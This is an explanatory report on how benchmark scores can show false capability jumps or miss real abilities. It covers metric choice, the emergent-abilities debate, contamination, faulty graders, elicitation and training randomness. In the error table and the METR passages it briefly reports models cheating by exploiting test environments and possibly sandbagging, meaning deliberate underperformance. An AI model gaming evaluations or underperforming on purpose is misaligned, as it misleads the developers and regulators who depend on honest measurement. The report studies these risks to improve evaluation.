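# Telling real AI capability gains from measurement errors and weak testing

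## What an AI test score measures and the two ways of misreading it

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Some benchmarks are exams, such as GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions with four options each. Others test practical work, such as SWE-bench Verified, in which a model writes code to fix 500 real problems reported in open-source software projects, and each fix counts if it passes a set of software tests. Developers publish benchmark scores with most new models, and much of what outsiders know about the pace of AI progress comes from comparing those scores.

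A test result is a capability signal: an observation that people take as evidence that AI ability has changed, or has stayed where it was. Capability itself means what a model can do under the best conditions a realistic user could give it, and nobody observes that directly. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that a benchmark score is therefore an inference, and that most evaluators leave its assumptions unstated. They start from classical test theory, a model from educational testing in which an observed score is the true score plus random error that averages out to zero. AI models break this assumption, because their results also shift systematically with circumstances that have nothing to do with ability. For a model's result on item *i*, Jo and Wilson write

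$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability on the item, $s(x_i)$ is the shift from the item's phrasing, $r(h)$ is the shift from settings such as the randomness of the output, $g(c)$ is the shift from context such as standing instructions, and $\epsilon_i$ is noise. Repeating the test reduces the noise but not a shift that every repeat shares, so an evaluator who runs an awkward prompt a thousand times gets a very precise score that is still off by the shift from the phrasing.

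Even a perfect estimate of $\theta$ would be an incomplete guide to what people care about. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, distinguishes the measurement, the thing measured and the thing people care about. Rankings tend to hold from one to the next, so a model that scores higher on a maths benchmark is probably better at maths, but the sizes of the differences don't. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is not necessarily 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4. A benchmark's name is also an unreliable guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), an analysis of fifty-six benchmarks, reports that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, as measures of the concepts they are supposed to cover.

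### From task to number

Nine choices go into a published score: tasks, model version, prompt, scaffold, computation, attempts, grader, metric and aggregation.

Each task needs defined inputs and a criterion of success, and the evaluator has to run every task. But OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of infrastructure trouble, according to *Why benchmarking is hard* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks. The score also depends on the model version and the company that serves it. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosts, some hosts cut answers short and some returned errors, which counted as wrong answers. One host failed to receive the setting for reasoning effort, so all three effort levels performed alike.

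The prompt and the temperature (the setting for randomness) also vary between tests. Epoch AI compared four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each worded the instructions differently, with default temperatures of 0, 0.5 or 1. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on one model, the model's average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance can produce on 198 questions.

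For tasks with many steps, evaluators put the model inside a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Removing tools can lower a score far more. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a reproduction of four benchmarks, found that o4-mini's score on materials-science problems fell from 74% to 38% without tools.

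The evaluator also decides how long the model may reason, how much time it gets, and how much memory its programs may use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, varied only the computing resources in an experiment described in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of technical work at a command line, changed by 6 percentage points. On one task under tight limits, some models ran out of memory while installing their usual software libraries, before writing any of the solution.

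The number of attempts can matter more than any of this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, from pass^k, the chance that all of them do. A model that solves a task 75% of the time has a pass@3 of 1 − 0.25³, about 98%, and a pass^3 of 0.75³, about 42%. Both figures are correct. Pass@k suits a user who needs one good answer and can recognise it, and pass^k suits a user who needs the system to work every time.

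A grader marks each output. The grader may be a text comparison, a suite of software tests, a second language model working from a rubric, or a person. Graders also make mistakes. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" by finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

The metric turns marked outputs into a number. Exact match gives credit only when the whole answer is right. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a given rate, usually 50%. Aggregation then combines the results across tasks. A plain average treats every question as equally informative, whereas item response theory, a statistical method used in many adaptive exams, accounts for each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones.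 Jo and Wilson point out that item response theory can produce different ability estimates for two models with the same accuracy.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when people read a signal as a capability gain but no gain of that size took place. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a 100-problem algebra test where its predecessor scored 50, and its training data included a website with 20 of the problems and their solutions. If both models score 50 on fresh problems, the 20-point rise is a false alarm.

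A miss occurs when someone judges a capability to be absent, or weaker than it is. Suppose an agency asks a model to find security flaws in twenty programs, but allows only one attempt at each and gives it no way to run code. The model finds none, and the agency reports that the model lacks the skill. A month later, a student connects the same model to a command line, and it finds eight flaws.

Eight sources of error produce most cases of both kinds.

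| Source of error | Where it enters the chain | Effect on the score | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric | Metric | Either way | An all-or-nothing rule hides partial progress, then shows it all at once |
| Scale and sample | Tasks, aggregation | Either way | Few tasks leave room for luck; near 0% or 100% the score has no room to move |
| Contamination | Model version | Up | Training data contained test items, answers or close copies |
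| Faulty tasks | Tasks, grader | Either way | Strict tests reject correct work; lax tests accept incomplete work |
| Cheating | Scaffold, grader | Up, if it counts as success | The model exploits the test environment or breaks the task's rules |
| Changed conditions | Model version to attempts | Either way | Two scores come from different set-ups |
| Weak elicitation | Prompt to attempts | Down | Poor prompts, missing tools or too little computation |
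| Sandbagging | The model's own conduct | Down | The model underperforms deliberately |

Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, by prompting, tools, scaffolding, more computation or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score that better elicitation would have produced, and it can be large. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

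A single score can contain several of these errors, and they can cancel out. Suppose a model can solve 60 of the 100 tasks in a benchmark. Strict tests reject 12 of its 60 correct solutions, and lax tests accept 12 of its 40 incorrect ones. The score is 60 − 12 + 12 = 60, which is accurate even though the grader misjudged 24 tasks. A second model has the same ability, but its training data happened to include the unstated requirements behind the strict tests. It passes those 12 tasks too and scores 72. Anyone who had checked the first score and found it accurate would read the second as a 12-point gain in ability.

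Real benchmarks have shown both faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, some because their tests were too strict and others because their tests were too lax. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reported both flawed tests and training leakage. Epoch AI reran GPQA for the best models of many developers and found that most self-reported scores matched its own. This is good evidence that developers seldom inflate their results, but it doesn't rule out contamination or faulty items, because a rerun repeats the same questions on the same model.

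### Who acts on these signals

Developers use scores to decide whether a model is safe to release and what safeguards it needs. OpenAI, for example, uses its results in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A miss can lead a developer to release a dangerous capability to the public without the necessary safeguards, while a false alarm causes delay and unnecessary restrictions.

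Independent evaluators check those judgements, sometimes before release. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning during its evaluation. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it also found many cases of cheating. The same review therefore checked for scores that were too low and scores that were too high. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

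Governments use scores to understand risks and to choose what to buy. The British institute's results inform its government's view of AI risk. In the United States, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the federal standards institute NIST, introduces draft guidance for technical staff but lists procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. Ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, including the European Union, Japan and Kenya, issued shared guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). They ask evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run any tests.

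Forecasters care about how fast scores rise. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from roughly five. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 soon scored about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally but still concluded that the forecast had been much too low.

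ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a plausible systematic error in the human task times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant tried. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend can therefore be more confident than a regulator who compares one model's horizon with a fixed threshold. Even so, a steady doubling of the horizon need not mean steady growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI systems than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

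### The order of the checks

Someone monitoring AI progress rarely has the time or access to investigate everything. It makes sense to start with checks that need only existing data and could show that none of a score increase reflects a real capability gain, and to leave new model runs until late in the investigation.

1. Change the scoring rule. Rescoring saved outputs with a metric that gives partial credit needs no new runs, and if the jump disappears, the claim of a sudden gain goes with it.
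2. Check the scale, the sample size and the ceiling. This is arithmetic on published figures. While at it, compare the reported settings: Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of under 3 percentage points on agent benchmarks until the configurations are documented and matched. Scores near the top also carry less information. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on a hard maths test fixes a model's general capability index to within 0.75 points, and a score of 95% only to within 4.
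3. Look for contamination. Find out whether the test items were public before training ended, then compare results on fresh items of the same kind.
4. Audit the tasks and the graders. This takes skilled people, but a sample of passed and failed tasks often suffices to show whether the faults are common enough to matter.
5. Search the transcripts, the full records of each attempt, for cheating. Outsiders often cannot get them.
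6. Match the conditions and strengthen the elicitation. Both mean running the models again, perhaps many times.
7. Triangulate: test what remains of the claim with different kinds of evidence that would fail for different reasons.

The order can change when the evidence is already available. A monitor who has transcripts from an agent test should look for cheating early, because how cheating is scored can matter more than everything else on the list. METR (2026) estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if cheated tasks counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

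Anthropic warns that when a frontier model appears to lack an ability, scoring 0% over many attempts, the cause is most often a broken task. The easiest first check is to submit a known correct solution and see whether the grader accepts it. If it does, reading a few failed transcripts will show whether the model refused, misread the instructions or lacked a tool. Stronger elicitation is worth trying only after these checks.

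## Checking whether the scoring rule made the jump

The first check, changing the scoring rule, comes from a dispute over what happens as language models get larger. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

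Arithmetic was one of the clearest cases. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then jumped at 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The scores of Google's LaMDA models jumped in the same way at 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, and models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

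Nobody could have forecast these rises by extending the smaller models' curves. That worried safety researchers, because dangerous abilities might arrive with as little warning as useful ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed that the models had improved steadily and the metric had made that improvement look like a jump.

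### How exact match bends a smooth curve

Language models write in tokens, which are chunks of text such as a word, part of a word or a digit. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, and average loss tends to fall smoothly as models grow. Schaeffer and colleagues assume for illustration that it follows a power law in the number of parameters *N*, with constants *c* and α (α is negative). The probability *p* of getting a token right is then

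$$p(N) = e^{-\text{loss}(N)} = \exp\left(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\right)$$

which climbs smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the right answer is *L* tokens long and the metric is exact match. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the chance of a fully correct answer is

$$\text{exact match} \approx p^L$$

Another metric, token edit distance, counts the tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. Its expected value is about *L*(1 − *p*), a straight line in *p*. For a 30-token answer, the two metrics give very different pictures of the same four models:

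| Tokens right (*p*) | Wrong tokens per answer, 30(1 − *p*) | Exact match, *p*³⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens fell at every step, but anyone who saw only the last column would think that the first model lacked the ability and the last had acquired it. Raising per-token accuracy from 80% to 81% adds only 0.06 percentage points to exact match, while raising it from 98% to 99% adds 19 points.

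The bend also appears when the horizontal axis shows model size. Exact match equals $e^{-L \times \text{loss}}$, so halving the loss takes the square root of the score. Starting from 0.12%, successive halvings give 3.5%, 19%, 43% and 66%. Under a power law, each halving requires multiplying *N* by the same factor, so these points are evenly spaced on the logarithmic scale that researchers use for model size. The score stays near zero and then rises sharply, even though the loss falls smoothly.

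When answers are longer, the jump in exact match appears at a larger model size. A 5-token answer reaches 50% exact match when *p* is 87%, but a 30-token answer needs a *p* of nearly 98%. This fits the list that Wei and colleagues compiled, in which GPT-3 acquires three-digit addition and subtraction at 13 billion parameters and the four- and five-digit versions at 175 billion. This isn't proof, because longer sums also involve more carrying, which may make each digit harder.

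### When 0% does not mean zero

A test with 100 items cannot produce a score between 0% and 1%. The first model in the table gets 0.12% of answers entirely right, so the chance that it gets none of 100 items right is (1 − 0.0012)¹⁰⁰, or about 89%. Most evaluators who ran this test would therefore report a score of zero, and a chart would show a flat line where the success rate is actually rising. They would need about 2,500 items for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

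The calculation also works in reverse, from success rate to per-token accuracy. A model that gets none of 100 items right could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A model with a 3% success rate on 30-token answers gets 89% of its tokens right.

Repeated sampling can detect low success rates without the expense of writing thousands of new test items. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) sampled answers to each item until the model had succeeded *r* times. If this took *K* attempts, they estimated its success rate as *r*/*K*. With up to 100,000 attempts per item, they detected success rates of around 1 in 100,000 in small models that ordinary tests would score at zero. These rates rose steadily with model size.

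Hu and colleagues also used the method to make forecasts. They trained a series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and predicted the largest one's results from the others. On HumanEval, a programming test, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a task that researchers often cite as an example of emergence, their two fitting methods predicted 0.24% and 0.31%, and the actual rate was 0.26%. The experiment shows that models can improve while their test scores stay near zero. It is weaker evidence about how well the forecasts would hold for a frontier model, because all of these models are tiny by current standards.

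A tiny success rate can matter in practice. If each attempt is a fresh draw, a model that succeeds 0.12% of the time has a pass@1,000 of 71%, so a user who can easily check answers could find the model useful even though its published score is 0%. Evaluators can therefore miss a useful capability on the flat part of the curve, before the steep part causes any false alarm.

### When errors are not independent

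The formula *p*^*L* assumes that an error on one token doesn't change the chance of an error on the next. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is false but defend the formula as an approximation that reproduces the shape of the published curves.

When token errors are not independent, the exact-match score can differ greatly from the formula's prediction. Suppose a model gets 99% of tokens right on half of the questions and 61% on the other half, for an average of 80%. Its exact-match score on 30-token answers is then about 37%, where the formula gives 0.1%. If every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, exact match equals per-token accuracy and the curve has no bend. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce. A model that makes exactly one mistake in every 30-token answer has a per-token accuracy of 97% and an exact-match score of zero.

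Experiments on more recent models confirm that errors are linked. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1) eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing lists and adding long numbers, using about 200,000 prompts. The independent-error formula fitted the results badly. They propose instead that small inaccuracies build up as the model processes a long text, and that a wrong token appears once the total crosses a threshold. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy *a* on a task of length *c*, with a noise rate *r*, becomes

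$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

If accuracy is 50% at length 100, this gives 94% at length 50 and 16% at length 200, whereas independent errors would give 71% and 25%. So real accuracy can stay high for longer and then drop more steeply than *p*^*L* predicts. The full formula fitted almost every combination of task and model, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use a particular method.

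Raju and Netrapalli's Tower of Hanoi experiment is their most useful one for judging whether a model really lacks an ability. In this puzzle, the player moves disks between pegs. Earlier researchers had interpreted a sudden fall in accuracy on long versions as a collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli put an explicit algorithm in the prompt so that the models didn't have to work out a solution, but accuracy still collapsed. This suggests that the models failed because small errors accumulated. A sudden change in accuracy as tasks get longer, like one as models get larger, can therefore occur without a sudden change in the underlying ability. This also matters for time horizons.

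For other kinds of text, *p*^*L* may overstate how much length reduces the chance of a correct answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors concentrate on a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, while grammar and context nearly determine the rest. If so, doubling an answer's length reduces that chance only slightly unless it also adds key tokens.

None of this supports the claim of a sudden jump, but it does mean that a monitor shouldn't raise an average per-token accuracy to the power *L* and treat the result as the score the model should have had. The formula shows how an artefact could arise, but someone has to rescore real outputs to find out whether one did.

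### Testing the argument on real models

Schaeffer and colleagues did this first with the four GPT-3 models then available to the public, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When the researchers rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the improvement was gradual.

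They then went back to exact-match scoring and generated more test problems. Every model in the family, including the smallest, now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as *p*^*L* predicts. This is the best evidence in the paper, because the models and the tasks stayed the same throughout. Still, it covers two arithmetic tasks and one model family, and four models give few points for judging whether a curve is smooth.

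For most other model families, the researchers had only published scores to work with, so they used BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they divided the range of scores by the typical change in score between neighbouring model sizes. A high value suggests that one change was much larger than the rest. By this measure, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. In a separate list that Wei had labelled by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities. Multiple-choice grade gives 1 if the model puts the most probability on the right option and 0 otherwise.

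The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks. If most BIG-Bench results used those two metrics, they would account for most of the jumps even if the jumps were real. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that BIG-Bench often scores one task by several metrics, and that the other metrics showed no emergence. They also ran a more direct test, using the LaMDA outputs included in BIG-Bench to rescore tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade had jumped. The jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

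A jump on BIG-Bench can also appear by luck. With 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, there are some 88,000 combinations (the paper's figure of about a million is too high), and a researcher who looks through enough of them will find some that look emergent.

The last experiment created jumps on purpose. Computer vision researchers had not reported emergent abilities, so Schaeffer and colleagues trained small image models of several sizes and changed the metrics. In networks trained to compress and reconstruct photographs, average error fell smoothly with size. When the researchers counted an image as "reconstructed" only if its error was below a cutoff, a sharp jump appeared. They produced another by giving a model credit only if it classified every handwritten character in a sequence correctly. These results show that a metric can create a jump when models are improving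 smoothly, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose this way.

Wei and colleagues anticipated part of the argument in 2022, when they warned that exact match could make gradual gains look like emergence. They measured the loss on six BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even among small models whose headline scores were flat. But they thought the explanation was incomplete. On three tasks that require written answers, the jumps remained under metrics that give partial credit, such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the word sequences that an answer shares with a reference text. Jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick an option, not get a whole sequence of tokens right.

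The first objection is much weaker than it seems, because BLEU and ROUGE are also sharp metrics. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, both fell steeply when the per-token error rate rose only from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a three-word answer that matches the reference perfectly, because the score also depends on matching four-word sequences, which a three-word answer can't contain. The second objection can be answered too, because picking an option involves a threshold. The probability of the right option can rise for a long time without changing the score, until it exceeds that of the most probable wrong option.

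The mirage paper's conclusions became more modest between preprint and publication. The preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities. The published version calls it possibly responsible for some of them, and adds that nothing in the paper rules out real ones. Schaeffer was bolder in a publicity piece, Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". That would follow only if evaluators were already tracking the right tasks with graded metrics and large enough tests.

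### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

On multiple-choice tests, a model's loss predicts its score poorly, even when the loss changes smoothly and the score jumps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* They tested five model families on twelve benchmarks and followed the calculation from loss to accuracy step by step.

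1. The model assigns a probability to the text of the correct option, out of everything it could have written.
2. The evaluator discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1.
3. The model scores 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, and 0 if not.

At each step, the researchers checked how closely the result for each question tracked training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability from step 1 had a correlation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% after step 2 and fell further after step 3.

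Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to forecast mainly because it depends on how the model divides probability among the wrong options. Suppose a model gives 40% to the correct answer to a four-option question. It scores 1 if the other 60% is spread evenly, at 20% each, but 0 if all 60% is on one wrong option. A forecaster who knows only how probability on the right answer grows with scale can't tell these cases apart. Averaging over many questions doesn't fix this, because a shift of probability between two wrong options can flip a question from right to wrong without any opposite shift to cancel it.

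The Brier score has the same weakness. In this example it is 0.48 when the wrong options share the remaining probability equally and 0.72 when one of them has it all (lower is better), although the model gave the right answer a 40% probability both times. Schaeffer and colleagues found in the 2024 study that switching from accuracy to the Brier score did not restore predictability. This is consistent with the LaMDA result, because a graded metric can remove a jump from a chart after the fact and still be a poor basis for a forecast. For multiple-choice tests, it is better to track the logarithm of the probability from step 1.

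Forecasting has improved since then. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes earlier research in which graded metrics based on likelihood made performance on MMLU and four other benchmarks over 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a neural network on individual token losses and past accuracy. Its predictions for 66 tasks were off by 2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. So an accuracy score that surprised people who tracked average loss may have been predictable in principle.

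### How to rescore a reported jump

Suppose a developer reports that its new model scores 74% on a test where the previous one scored 0%. To check whether the scoring rule caused the jump, a monitor needs both models' stored outputs, the reference answers and, for multiple-choice questions, the probabilities each model assigned to the options. If the developer has published only the scores, the check has to wait until someone can rerun the models.

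**The monitor can rescore the outputs with a graded metric.** Token edit distance divided by answer length suits short exact answers. For programming tasks, the share of software tests that the code passes is a reasonable substitute for all-or-nothing credit. The monitor should choose the metric before seeing the results, because trying enough metrics can make a jump disappear as easily as create one. It also helps to test the metric by randomly corrupting 5%, 10% and 20% of the tokens in correct answers and checking whether the score falls in proportion, a test that BLEU would fail.

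Partial credit can overstate a model's ability. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to get it right without learning to multiply. If most of the gradual improvement comes from easy tokens like this, the smooth curve is weak evidence about the ability being tested. Hu and colleagues also object that people care about exact match itself, and replacing it with a smoother metric doesn't explain why exact match rose. A monitor should therefore report both exact match and partial credit.

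One check is to keep the original metric and add test items until the test can detect low success rates. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, the test needs about 3 divided by the success rate that would matter, or 300 items for a rate of 1% and 3,000 for 0.1%. Sampling repeatedly on the existing items is easier than adding new ones, but it only measures performance on those items. It also works badly for multiple choice, because guessing succeeds a quarter of the time on questions with four options.

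**Adding intermediate models.** In the 30-token example, a chart with only the first and last models would jump from 0.1% to 74%. Adding the two models between them, at 4% and 21%, shows a curve instead. Intermediate models can be other sizes from the same family or checkpoints, which are copies that developers save during training.

The results can point in different directions, and some implicate a different source of error:

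| Result | What it means |
|---|---|
| The graded score rose steadily through the earlier models | The metric made the improvement look sudden |
| The larger test finds rare successes in the older models, and more of them in the better ones | The score of 0% was a miss caused by a small test |
| The larger test still finds no successes | The true rate is below about 3 divided by the number of items; the ability may be absent |
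| The intermediate models lie along a curve | The jump was a gap in the data |
| Exact match jumped but the graded score barely moved | Suspect formatting, the grader or changed test conditions |
| The graded score jumped at the same point | This metric did not make the jump |

Exact match can jump while other metrics barely change, which is easy to overlook. Suppose the old model wrote "12,400" where the answer key had "12400". Exact match gives that answer zero, though it differs from the key by only a comma. If the new model leaves out the commas, its score can rise from 0% to 74% without any improvement in arithmetic at all.

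A graded score that rises steadily refutes only the claim that the ability appeared suddenly. The new model still gets 74% of the answers right, which is a large gain for a user who needs complete answers. A regulator deciding whether the model is dangerous should act on the 74%, while a forecaster should use the graded curve, which would have given earlier warning.

If the graded score also jumps, the scoring rule can't be the explanation. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that metric choice explains some reported jumps but not all, and *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found sharp rises in a graded score, the probability of the correct token.

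## Jumps that remain after the metric is changed

Some jumps remain after the metric is changed, and others disappear but still matter. Jason Wei makes both points in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the mirage argument. He accepts that some tasks improve smoothly under a graded metric, but thinks users often care about exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but neither is useful, and any rule for giving them partial credit would be arbitrary.

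Wei adds that a smooth substitute metric would be valuable if researchers could use it to predict exact-match scores from smaller models, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could. Testing enough model sizes might turn every jump into a curve, but researchers still couldn't predict the rise from the flat part of the curve. Some breaks also appear in the loss itself, such as a large kink that breaks the earlier trend on a BIG-Bench task involving the phonetic alphabet.

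The sum example concerns whether a jump matters in use, the flat curve concerns whether anyone could have predicted it, and the phonetic task concerns whether the change is abrupt. The debate often merges these questions, but answering yes to one doesn't imply yes to the others.

### Breaks on continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, plotted test scores against pretraining loss, the average loss on the text a model learns from. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints on 12 datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size.

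On eight of the datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. The four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams by the probability each model gave to the correct option, and the break remained. The Brier score improved before the break, but they argue that this improvement did not come from knowledge. Suppose a model knows nothing, and on each four-option question it puts 70% on an option picked at random and 10% on each of the others. Its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to put 25% on every option, its score improves to 0.75, though it still knows none of the answers. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a break in knowledge. This is a reason for caution about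 the LaMDA experiment, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

Scores rose gradually once the loss fell below 2.2, so the break is a bend in the curve rather than a leap. The GSM8K result also rests on exact match alone. The figure of 2.2 depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a monitor can't apply it to another developer's models. But Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, also found breaks in a probability-based score, on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

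### How luck in training can look like a threshold

Training starts from random parameter values and uses data in a random order. A number called the seed fixes both, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds can turn out differently. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so they don't see this variation.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that handled the longer sums and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained when the researchers scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous counterpart to exact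 match.

Suppose the chance that a training run learns a skill is 30% at one model size and 60% at the next. With one run at each size, there is a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that the smaller model fails and the larger one succeeds, which would look like emergence. There is also a 12% chance that the smaller model succeeds and the larger one fails. Each model either has the skill or lacks it, but the size at which the jump appears depends partly on chance.

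Fully training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated this. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last layer to random values 80 times, and trained each copy further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mix, the smaller model's copies split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because it failed to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The loss showed the same split. All copies of the larger model scored around 25% or better.

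So a jump can be real on every metric and still come mostly from the test's format. Zhao and colleagues think that format explains MMLU's jumps in general. But Du and colleagues found that their models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, which suggests that format isn't the whole explanation. They suspect that MMLU is harder than RACE.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that luck had a similar effect in Pythia, a family of open models, with ten seeds per size. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, some of the smallest models never succeeded, while all ten did at 160 million and at 410 million parameters. The skill appeared at different points in training in different runs. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes other research in which most runs acquired their abilities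 at similar stages. Luck probably matters most near the smallest size that can learn a skill. Nobody knows how much results vary between runs for frontier models, which cost too much to train repeatedly.

### Sudden changes within one training run

Comparing checkpoints from a single run is cleaner because the model's size and the test stay the same. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, studied a 9-million-parameter model learning three-digit addition and a 40-million-parameter model learning from Wikipedia. In the addition experiment, they measured the loss on each token every 20 training steps. They divided each change in loss among the directions in which the parameters had moved, then grouped tokens whose loss had changed at similar times.

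This grouping revealed skills that the average loss had hidden. In one group, 97% of the tokens required carrying a digit, whereas no group based on ordinary loss exceeded about 52%. The average looked smooth because it combined many changes that happened at different times, so it doesn't show that each skill improved smoothly. About 36% of the groups accelerated most sharply after the average loss had levelled off. This is better evidence of when the changes happened than of whether they were sudden, because even a gentle curve has a point of sharpest acceleration.

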